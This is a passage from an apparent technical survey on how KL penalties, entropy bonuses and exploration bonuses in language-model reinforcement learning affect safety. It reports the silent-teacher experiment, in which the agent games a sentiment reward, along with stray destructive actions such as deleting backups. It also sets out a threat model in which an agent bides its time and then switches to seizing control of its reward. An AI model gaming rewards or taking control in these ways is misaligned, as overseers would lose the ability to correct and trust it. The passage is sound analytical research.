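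Reports of drift can also make it seem smaller than it is. The divergence for a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, but training software often reports or penalizes the average per token. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, divides the sum by the length of the output. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over an agent run of 50,000 tokens. That is enough to make an act certain even if the base model gave it a probability of about 2 in 10²². Most drift probably goes into harmless changes of wording, spread across the text. But the average is the same whether all 50 nats come from wording or 36 come from wording and 14 from a single dangerous command.

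### Closeness to an imitator

A KL penalty can only make a model safe if the base model is safe. Developers would ideally measure an agent's drift from a person they trust, but they can only measure its drift from a model that predicts what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a model does not keep an agent close to the person.

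Suppose a trusted administrator would never delete the backups, but an imitator that has seen too little of her work to be sure gives deletion a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the administrator from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the administrator, because the agent sometimes deletes the backups and she never would. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third must be close to each other.

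Pretraining reduces the KL divergence of the human data from the model. This penalizes a model heavily for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for leaving some probability on things they never do. Reinforcement learning can then amplify these leftover probabilities. Cohen and colleagues do not blame KL divergence itself, since a common alternative, total variation distance, does worse. It measures absolute differences in probability, and if developers capped it instead, the agent would shift probability only toward the highest-scoring acts, even if a perfectly trustworthy base policy would never choose them.

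### Situations without precedent

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that performs Solomonoff induction. The imitator treats every computable way of behaving as a hypothesis about the demonstrators, with a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that computes it. It updates these weights on what the demonstrators did and predicts with the weighted average. The agent tries to maximise a utility function *U*, such as the sum of its rewards, while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator within a fixed budget.

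Now suppose that something happens for the first time, an event *E*. The theorem states that a policy exists that gets as close as one likes to the maximum utility from then on, and whose divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something, *v* is the utility the policy must exceed, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and *d* is a constant for the planning code. The bound does not depend on how well the demonstrators behaved or on how long the agent acts after the event.

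The proof pairs every hypothesis with a double that behaves exactly like the original until *E* happens and then switches to maximising *U*. The double's program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2 to the power of −Δ times the original's. *E* has never happened before, so the two have made identical predictions and the data cannot have changed their relative weights. When *E* happens, the doubles therefore hold at least about 2 to the power of −Δ of the total weight, and the imitator assigns at least about that probability to the maximiser's whole future course of action. The agent incurs the KL penalty for switching to that course only once, however long it continues.

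If Δ were 20 bits, the doubles would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the switch would add at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence. A program that contains a planner is likely to be much longer. At 1,000 bits the bound is 693 nats, far above a tight KL budget. But an agent allowed 0.001 nats per token, with any unused allowance carried over, would accumulate that much in about 700,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can imitate the base model until a suitable event and use its budget afterwards.

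More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by including more of the simple events, so that those still unprecedented are harder to describe. This happens extremely slowly. An agent's trillionth step, for instance, is unprecedented when it occurs and very easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

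The theorem describes a danger that comes from novelty but does not involve optimism. Unlike R-max, the agent here may estimate every action's reward correctly. It is the imitator that is uncertain, and this reduces the KL penalty for behaving unlike a person. The objective does not reward the agent for reaching an unfamiliar situation. A long-term planner might still seek one out, but only for the reward it expects there, and since simple new events keep occurring anyway, it could just wait.

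Whether the switch is harmful depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues assume that achieving near-maximal reward is dangerous, because an advanced agent could secure it permanently only by taking control of the process that determines its reward. If the reward measured exactly what the developers wanted, maximising it would be fine.

### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model with no further training. The reinforcement learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The experimenters measured how far the teacher drifted from the same Mixtral model.

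They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as is common in practice, but could not find a suitable strength. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it had found a high-scoring strategy, or the penalty kept it from learning anything. They then designed the network so that the agent could not exceed a total KL limit for the episode, and gradually raised this limit to 10 or 20 nats during training. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

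With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty teacher turn usually leads to an empty student turn, which the rating program scores as neutral (0.5). Empty turns use few tokens, so many more rewards fit into an episode. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or reliably force empty replies, but it used nearly all of that budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

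Most of the teacher's KL divergence from the base model came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, the base model is also likely to produce another, so continuing adds little divergence. This explains why a longer conversation did not weaken the effect. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, the share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token was half as large. They advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence.

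GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

The experiment also illustrates how a base model can differ from the people it imitates. With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose text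 the model learned from.

Silence is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment did not test the theorem's most distinctive claim, that an unprecedented event loosens the constraint. It also did not test the premise that policies earning nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can specify them as "maximise this". The silent policy is instead simple because silence is easy to describe. The experiment does support the claim that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show, while incurring only a small KL penalty.

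The theorem's other weakness is that its imitator performs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, so no language model does it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. Their argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how many nats the switch would take in an actual model. The Mixtral result is better evidence of that, because the switch took only 10 to 20 nats in a real network.

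### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring drift from a more pessimistic imitator. They take the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), where it learns from a demonstrator in an environment that never resets.

This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. Suppose two hypotheses about the administrator are equally plausible. Under one, she archives old backups 98% of the time and deletes them 2% of the time. Under the other, she always archives them. An ordinary Bayesian imitator deletes them 1% of the time, so an agent could make deletion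 certain with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The pessimistic imitator archives them 98% of the time, asks 2% of the time and never deletes them, so no finite KL budget allows the agent to delete them.

The guarantee holds as long as the set of plausible hypotheses includes the true demonstrator. If the true demonstrator was among the initial candidates, the user can make this as likely as desired by including less plausible hypotheses. When the set includes the demonstrator, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator, which the ordinary imitator could not ensure.

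However, the agent sometimes has to stop and ask, and it may have no permitted action if the hypotheses disagree enough. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This still allows many requests. For example, a request probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step *t* satisfies the condition and leads to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

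Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all overlook the same possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent from radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

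### Rewards with extreme values

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward occasionally takes enormous values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence without being any more useful than the base model.

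Suppose that under the base model the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs with rewards above a million only once in 100,000 times also raises its average by at least 10, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The second policy behaves like the base model in all its other outputs, so if the extreme rewards come from measurement errors, it is hardly more useful than the base model.

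The result proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow as the penalty weakens. With light-tailed errors, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much the reward can increase. If the errors are also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the best policy arbitrarily useful.

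To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and examined their scores from two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might have found worse cases.

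Rewards of 0 or 1, as in most training with verifiable answers, cannot have heavy tails. That rules out this particular failure, but reward hacking can still occur, as it did in the silent teacher example, where rewards were also limited to the range from 0 to 1. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of usefulness. They also note that limiting the reward is harder to justify for some agents that act in the world. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

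### The penalty in current training

The original GRPO objective, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), includes a KL penalty, but many developers have since weakened or removed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls leaving it out common practice. It reports that this allows less restricted updates and did not lead to over-optimization or unstable training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying the penalty by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, was trained without the penalty because it and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of the two processors used.

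None of these reasons concerns dangerous actions, which matter little when a model only answers maths questions. There is also some evidence that the penalty adds little even for its intended purpose. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that an explicit penalty gave a higher measured reward than stopping training early at the same KL divergence, but no higher true reward.

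Other developers keep a penalty. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with KL divergence as a regularizer, in environments that closely imitate real sessions in the programming tool Cursor. It also reports that a widely used estimate of the divergence becomes extremely noisy when the divergence is large, which is when developers most need to know it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. But the models in that experiment started from scratch, and the KL term held them near their own recent behaviour, so it stabilised training without tying them to a pretrained model.

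A very weak penalty differs in principle from none. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims, uses a coefficient of 0.001 and says this leaves the model substantial freedom. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a successful output by $e^{1000}$, so the optimal policy almost always succeeds. But it keeps the base model's proportions among successful outputs, so a dangerous route to success that was a thousand times rarer than a safe one stays a thousand times rarer. Without a penalty, the objective makes no reference to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A policy that always succeeds by the dangerous route is then just as good as one that always succeeds by the safe route.

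In real training, such a small penalty may not preserve those proportions, and other settings can matter more. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) reports measurements from training a model to write music under several constraints. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the final KL divergence from 0.047 to 0.010. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised it from 0.006 to 0.157.

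## What entropy bonuses add

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its base model, whereas an entropy bonus rewards it for keeping its choices random. Developers use the bonus because reinforcement learning tends to make a model so confident in a few answers that it stops finding others. The bonus makes unlikely actions more likely, including those that are unlikely because they are bad, but unlike optimism, it doesn't favor actions because their results are unknown.

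### Why randomness runs out

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability over its options:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y).$$

Entropy *H* is zero if one option is certain and ln *k* if *k* options are equally likely, so $e^{H}$ is roughly the number of options the policy is choosing among. For language models, researchers usually report the average entropy per token.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why it falls. For an idealised training update with learning rate η, they show that

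$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(y),\,A(y)\big),$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.33 nats. If the common answer is right and training raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare answer is right and its probability rises to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. Pretrained models are more often right when they are confident, so the first case is more common and entropy falls overall.

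Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy *R* closely followed the curve

$$R = b - a\,e^{H},$$

with constants *a* and *b* fitted to each model and dataset. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, accuracy on this curve cannot exceed *b* − *a*. Using only the first 36 training steps of a family of models, Cui and colleagues predicted their final accuracy 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in programming.

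They caution that the relation may not be universal, because other training setups have produced different patterns. The curve also doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the plateau, since a model that has learned all it can from its data will also be confident. When they raised entropy artificially, they found no relation between entropy and accuracy.

Entropy also falls in agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If a task consisted of 50 choices with these entropies, the effective number of paths would fall from about 12,000 to 33. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, notes that a modest drop in entropy at each step can greatly reduce the variety of whole rollouts.

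### How a bonus flattens the base model

The effect of a bonus on dangerous actions is easiest to see alongside a KL penalty. For a single choice, with a penalty of strength β and a bonus of strength α, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \alpha H(\pi).$$

Writing out both terms and collecting those that contain $\ln\pi$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + (\alpha+\beta)H(\pi).$$

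This has the same form as a reward with an entropy bonus of strength α + β, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

The entropy bonus lowers the exponent on the base model's probability below 1, its value in the earlier formula for the KL penalty. This raises small probabilities relative to large ones. Suppose the base model almost always takes one action and takes another once in a million times, and both earn the same reward. If α is one ninth of β, the exponent is 0.9, and the rare action becomes about four millionths as likely as the common one. If α equals β, the exponent is 0.5, and the rare action becomes a thousandth as likely.

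The bonus also weakens the influence of the reward. In the earlier example, the base model was 1,000 times more likely to make a backup than to skip it, and skipping it earned 0.1 more. With β = 0.01 and no bonus, the optimal policy favoured skipping the backup by 22 to 1. A bonus with a coefficient equal to β reduces that to about 5 to 1. But if making and skipping the backup earn the same reward, the optimal policy favours making it by only 32 to 1 with the bonus, compared with 1,000 to 1 without it. So the bonus makes a model less likely to exploit a flawed reward, but also less likely to take precautions that the reward doesn't measure.

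Flattening matters more when there are many bad options. Suppose that besides one sensible token there are 100,000 unsuitable ones, each with a probability of one in 100 million, for a total of 0.1%. That total rises to 0.6% when α is one ninth of β, and to 91% when α equals β. If developers use an entropy bonus without a KL penalty, the base model drops out of the formula, and all options with the same reward become equally likely. Training usually stops long before it reaches this optimum.

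### Why this is not optimism

An entropy bonus is different from a reward for novelty, although the two can look alike. Entropy is the average of −ln π(*y*), which is largest for rare actions, but a rare action can be familiar. For example, an experienced administrator almost never deletes her backups, but she knows exactly what would happen if she did.

With the two slot machines, which pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average, the optimistic algorithm UCB1 plays the worse one at most about 2,800 times in expectation over a million plays, because its bonus shrinks as it learns. A learner that knows both averages exactly but has an entropy bonus of strength 0.1 plays the worse machine about 120,000 times in every million plays, for as long as the bonus lasts. If this learner also had a third machine that it had never played, and estimated its average at 0.5, it would choose that machine as often as the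 familiar one with the same average.

In the trap example, the familiar action is worth 14, and the untried one is worth 0.2 if its chance of being good is 1%. An agent that knew these values would take the untried action about once in a million choices with an entropy bonus of strength 1, and about 6% of the time with a bonus of strength 5. It would take the action just as often if it had studied it thoroughly and established that its value was 0.2.

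In the usual implementation, the entropy bonus at each token directly affects only the choice of that token, so it doesn't give the agent a particular state to reach. R-max, by contrast, plans how to reach unfamiliar states.

### How stray actions add up

The main hazard of an entropy bonus is therefore the stray action, which the model takes only because training has kept some probability on it. Over a long task, a stray action becomes likely even if the chance at each step is small. If that chance is ε, the chance of at least one stray action in *T* steps is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

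| Chance of a stray action per step | 32 steps | 512 steps | 8,192 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 7.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 56% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 40% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use this calculation to explain why entropy bonuses often work worse in language models than in simple games. A game may offer ten actions, most of them valid, whereas a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, most of them useless at any given point. They tested the explanation by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on answer length. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped with a 32-token limit, but neither helped at 512. A bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 at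 512, from 64.12% to almost zero. On maths problems, the two small bonuses helped at 512 tokens, but every bonus did harm from 4,096 tokens on.

The size of the bonus may explain part of this. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the entropy of one token is at most ln 150,000, or 11.9 nats. At α = 0.01, uniformly random output would receive a total bonus of 3.8 over 32 tokens, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At α = 0.001, the bonus would be only 0.38 over 32 tokens but 6.1 over 512. Training did not make the output random at α = 0.001, where accuracy on Countdown fell by less than one point at 512 tokens. The larger of the two models, with 7 billion parameters, gained slightly from the same bonus.

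Huang, Lu and colleagues let the model sample any token during training, but in testing they restricted it to the most probable tokens, which together made up 70% of the probability. This removes most stray tokens, so the accuracy losses mainly show how the bonus had changed the policy during training and don't directly measure stray actions. Restricting an agent in this way in everyday use would not undo any harmful action it had already taken in training.

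Many stray tokens would do no damage, because a garbled command usually returns an error message. A stray token is more dangerous if it leaves the command valid but changes, for instance, which folder gets deleted. All the tests above count correct answers, not harmful actions, though researchers have also tested entropy coefficients on agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated grids of squares.

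### Which unlikely tokens to protect

The evidence on plain bonuses is mixed. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers have achieved strong results both with and without a bonus.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. Adding an entropy bonus of 0.002 to GRPO lowered average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 57.43% to 50.40% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 48.56% to 23.32% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These are each run's best scores, so the drops don't merely reflect a collapse at the end of training.

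They attribute the failure to two kinds of unlikely token. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" can begin a new line of reasoning, but under GRPO the model gradually stops sampling them when their probability is low. The entropy bonus made words that are irrelevant in the middle of a proof, such as "cost" and "fine", more common without restoring the useful role of words like "wait".

As a remedy, Huang, Xu and colleagues protect only some unlikely tokens. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a token qualifies if it is among the least probable 1% in the batch, is more than 2% as likely as the top candidate at that position, and occurs in a rollout that scored below average. The training objective then penalizes the model for nearly eliminating plausible tokens there. Accuracy rose to 60.17% for the smaller model and 52.54% for the larger one. When they removed the 2% filter, accuracy collapsed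 and entropy exploded.

Other methods also intervene selectively. Huang, Lu and colleagues apply the bonus only among the two most probable tokens, or among those that together make up 99% of the probability. The 99% version raised the small model's accuracy on Countdown from 64.12% to 66.96%. Cui and colleagues limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, at most 0.2% of all tokens. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average maths accuracy from 45.8% to 52.2%.

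These filters exclude nonsensical tokens without distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. If an agent's two most probable tokens lead to the right folder and the wrong folder, an entropy bonus restricted to those two tokens pushes their probabilities closer together. Protecting plausible tokens in failed rollouts could also make the agent slower to unlearn a destructive command.

### Entropy methods for agents

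In agent training, entropy can also rise without a bonus. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained models on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy first fell as the models learned to format their actions correctly, then repeatedly surged and subsided. They trace the surges to the similarity between the model's internal representations of successful and failed rollouts. Training that makes failed rollouts less likely also lowers the probability of valid ones, so probability spreads to other outputs. During the surges, the models more often repeated sentences and selected product attributes that were not on the page. These wrong selections are stray actions, and they show that preventing entropy from collapsing does not by itself make exploration useful.

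*Long-MDR* describes an entropy bonus that trainers strengthen only when needed. If entropy keeps falling while the reward has stopped improving, they return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resume with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use the stronger bonus from the start because early training already contains plenty of exploration, and more randomness can interfere with learning from new successes. Waiting limits how long the model is exposed to extra stray actions, but the bonus is still undirected.

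A bonus does not specifically encourage tool use either. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trains agents to examine images with tools. An entropy bonus gave the best accuracy, but the share of rollouts that used tools fell from about 20% to 3% with the bonus and to 2% without it. A direct reward for tool use raised the share to 100% but improved accuracy only marginally.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) comes closest to favouring novelty, by adding a limited bonus to the advantage of tokens sampled where entropy is high. It reports that rare solutions tend to occur at such points, so the bonus may indirectly favour unfamiliar approaches. But the bonus depends on entropy and goes to whichever token the model sampled, familiar or not. Huang, Xu and colleagues also found that the tokens with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical terms and formatting symbols. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions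 in RLVR* (2025) adds that such methods often fail to control entropy because they strengthen learning where entropy changes most.

None of these methods counts how often the agent has tried an action or estimates how uncertain the action's consequences are. Entropy measures only how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model can put nearly all its probability on a command whose effects it has never observed, or divide it between two phrasings of the same harmless message.

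## Exploration bonuses and best-of-many objectives

Plain GRPO, KL penalties and entropy bonuses do not reward an action for being untried. Some researchers see this as a weakness, because a model that explores only by sampling may never find a good output that it rarely produces. Their two proposed remedies each bring back part of the classical hazard. Exploration bonuses reward outputs for being rare or uncertain. Best-of-many objectives score a model by the best of several attempts, so a failed attempt barely lowers the score.

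### Optimistic reward models

Several exploration bonuses were designed for preference training, in which a model writes two responses to a prompt and a person or another model picks the better one. Researchers usually assume that a response with reward *r* beats one with reward *r*′ with probability $e^{r}/(e^{r}+e^{r'})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that the policy itself contains a reward estimate:

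$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the recorded choices. Online DPO repeats the process with new responses from the current policy, so it explores passively.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows how slow this can be. Its example has only two actions and a base model that rarely takes the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy from the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. An optimistic learner would try both actions.

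Their algorithm, XPO, changes Online DPO in two ways. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with one from the base model. It then fits the policy to all the recorded choices while also minimising

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde{y}_i),$$

where the $\tilde{y}_i$ are the base model's responses so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. The new policy therefore gives these responses less probability than the recorded choices alone would justify.

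The constant in the formula above explains why this is optimism. For the best policy under the KL penalty, it equals *V*, the highest value any policy can reach after subtracting the penalty. If the reward of a base-model response stays fixed and its probability falls, the implied *V* rises. So among policies that fit the choices about equally well, XPO selects one that implies there are better responses elsewhere. The policy then produces some of those responses, and the next comparisons test whether they are better.

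Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover good responses, not on how well the base model covers them. In the two-action example, an even split between the actions covers every policy to within a factor of two, so the problem is easy however biased the base model is. The bound applies only to the number of comparisons. Foster and colleagues later proved that the base model's coverage still matters for the amount of computation. The bound assumes that each action has a fixed result and that every round starts from a fresh prompt. Nothing that goes wrong in one round can affect the next under these assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't cover traps.

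Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrive at almost the same method, SELM, from a different starting point. Many reward models can fit the same set of choices equally well, especially for responses that nobody has judged. SELM favours the one with the highest peak, by maximising

$$\alpha \max_y r(y) - L(r),$$

where *L* measures how badly the reward model fits the choices. After some modifications, this also becomes DPO with an extra term that lowers the probability of the base model's responses. Two models trained with SELM gained 16.24 and 11.75 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. These gains compare each model with its own starting point, not with the same training without the extra term, so they don't isolate the effect of optimism.

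Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, show how close optimism is to its opposite. Their method, VPO, fits a reward model by minimising

$$L(r) - s\,\alpha\, J^*(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best value that any policy could reach if *r* were the true reward, after the KL penalty. They set *s* to +1 when the learner can collect new choices and to −1 when it has only a fixed dataset. With +1, the learner favours hopeful reward models and tests them. With −1, it favours gloomy ones and stays close to responses it has evidence about, which makes sense when it can't test anything. A developer can therefore turn this optimist into a pessimist by changing one sign.

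The exploration bonus in XPO and SELM lowers the probability of the base model's responses, which is the same as increasing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the usual penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The penalty is large when the policy does things that the base model almost never does, while the bonus is large when the policy has stopped doing things that the base model often does. This matters for safety because those things may well include making backups and asking for confirmation, which the bonus makes less likely unless the preference data favour them.

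### A bonus that cancels itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the simplest version of this idea does nothing. In this version, the bonus is just $J^*(r)$, and training uses the ordinary KL penalty. For a given reward,

$$J^*(r) = \beta \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting DPO's implied reward, without its constant, gives

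$$\beta \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \ln \sum_y \pi(y) = \beta \ln 1 = 0.$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so training with it leads to the same policies as training without it.

This is because choices between responses reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to every response's reward raises a reward model's best value without changing its fit to the choices or the policy. Cen and colleagues had noticed this loophole and closed it by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed "calibration" distribution of responses. SELM closes it by measuring each reward relative to that of a response from the base model. Both methods leave a term that depends on the policy.

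The proof therefore applies to the bare formula but not to the training losses that SELM and VPO use. Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that those losses work in practice. They still object that VPO replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, which don't meet the zero-average condition. When they tested the bare formula under the KL penalty, its scores were identical to those of plain DPO, as the proof implies.

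Li and colleagues' objection doesn't affect XPO's guarantee. The proof relies on DPO's formula for the reward, which the best policy satisfies for each response separately, and they object only that this argument can't be extended to penalties other than KL divergence. They also prove that with some of those penalties, the bare bonus harms exploration by pulling the policy back toward the base model.

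Their own proposal, the General Exploratory Bonus, is a family of terms that push a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the rarer the response has been so far. In practice they judge rarity by the base model's probabilities. One of the simplest versions is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi(y).$$

Its slope with respect to π(*y*) is −π_ref(*y*). It therefore pushes down a response with probability 0.9 under the base model 900 times as hard as one with probability 0.001. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability taken from common responses goes to rare ones.

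The new bonus had a small effect in ordinary preference training. Models based on Mistral beat their starting model 78.4% of the time after plain DPO, 79.7% after XPO and 81.0% after the best version of the new bonus. With the bonus, models gave more responses that the base model rarely gives, but the share of distinct two-word sequences rose only from 0.2700 to at most 0.2738. The bonus made more difference on hard problems. Li and colleagues selected about 12,000 maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on these, average pass@16 on three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and 62.8% with the best version of the bonus.

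This bonus does favour outputs that the base model rarely produces, but a rare output is not necessarily an uncertain one. A base model may avoid a command because its training text contains many warnings against it, and the bonus would still reward the agent for trying it. The small size of the bonus limits the danger. Performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss, and it fell when the bonus was larger. In R-max, by contrast, optimism about unfamiliar actions outweighs everything the agent knows about familiar ones.

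### Counting answers

Other bonuses use counts, as UCB1, the upper confidence bound algorithm for slot machines, does. The obvious difficulty is that a language model hardly ever writes the same long text twice, so nearly every output has a count of one. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, avoid this by counting only final answers. In their maths datasets, even a large number of samples from the base model contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. They add to the advantage a multiple of

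$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

where *N*(*x*, *a*) is the number of times the model has given answer *a* to question *x*. The bonus is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 after four occurrences and 0.1 after a hundred.

They added it because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model concentrates on answers that worked elsewhere and so tries fewer different answers even on problems it hasn't solved. Over a whole training run, it solved fewer of the training questions than the base model did with the same number of samples.

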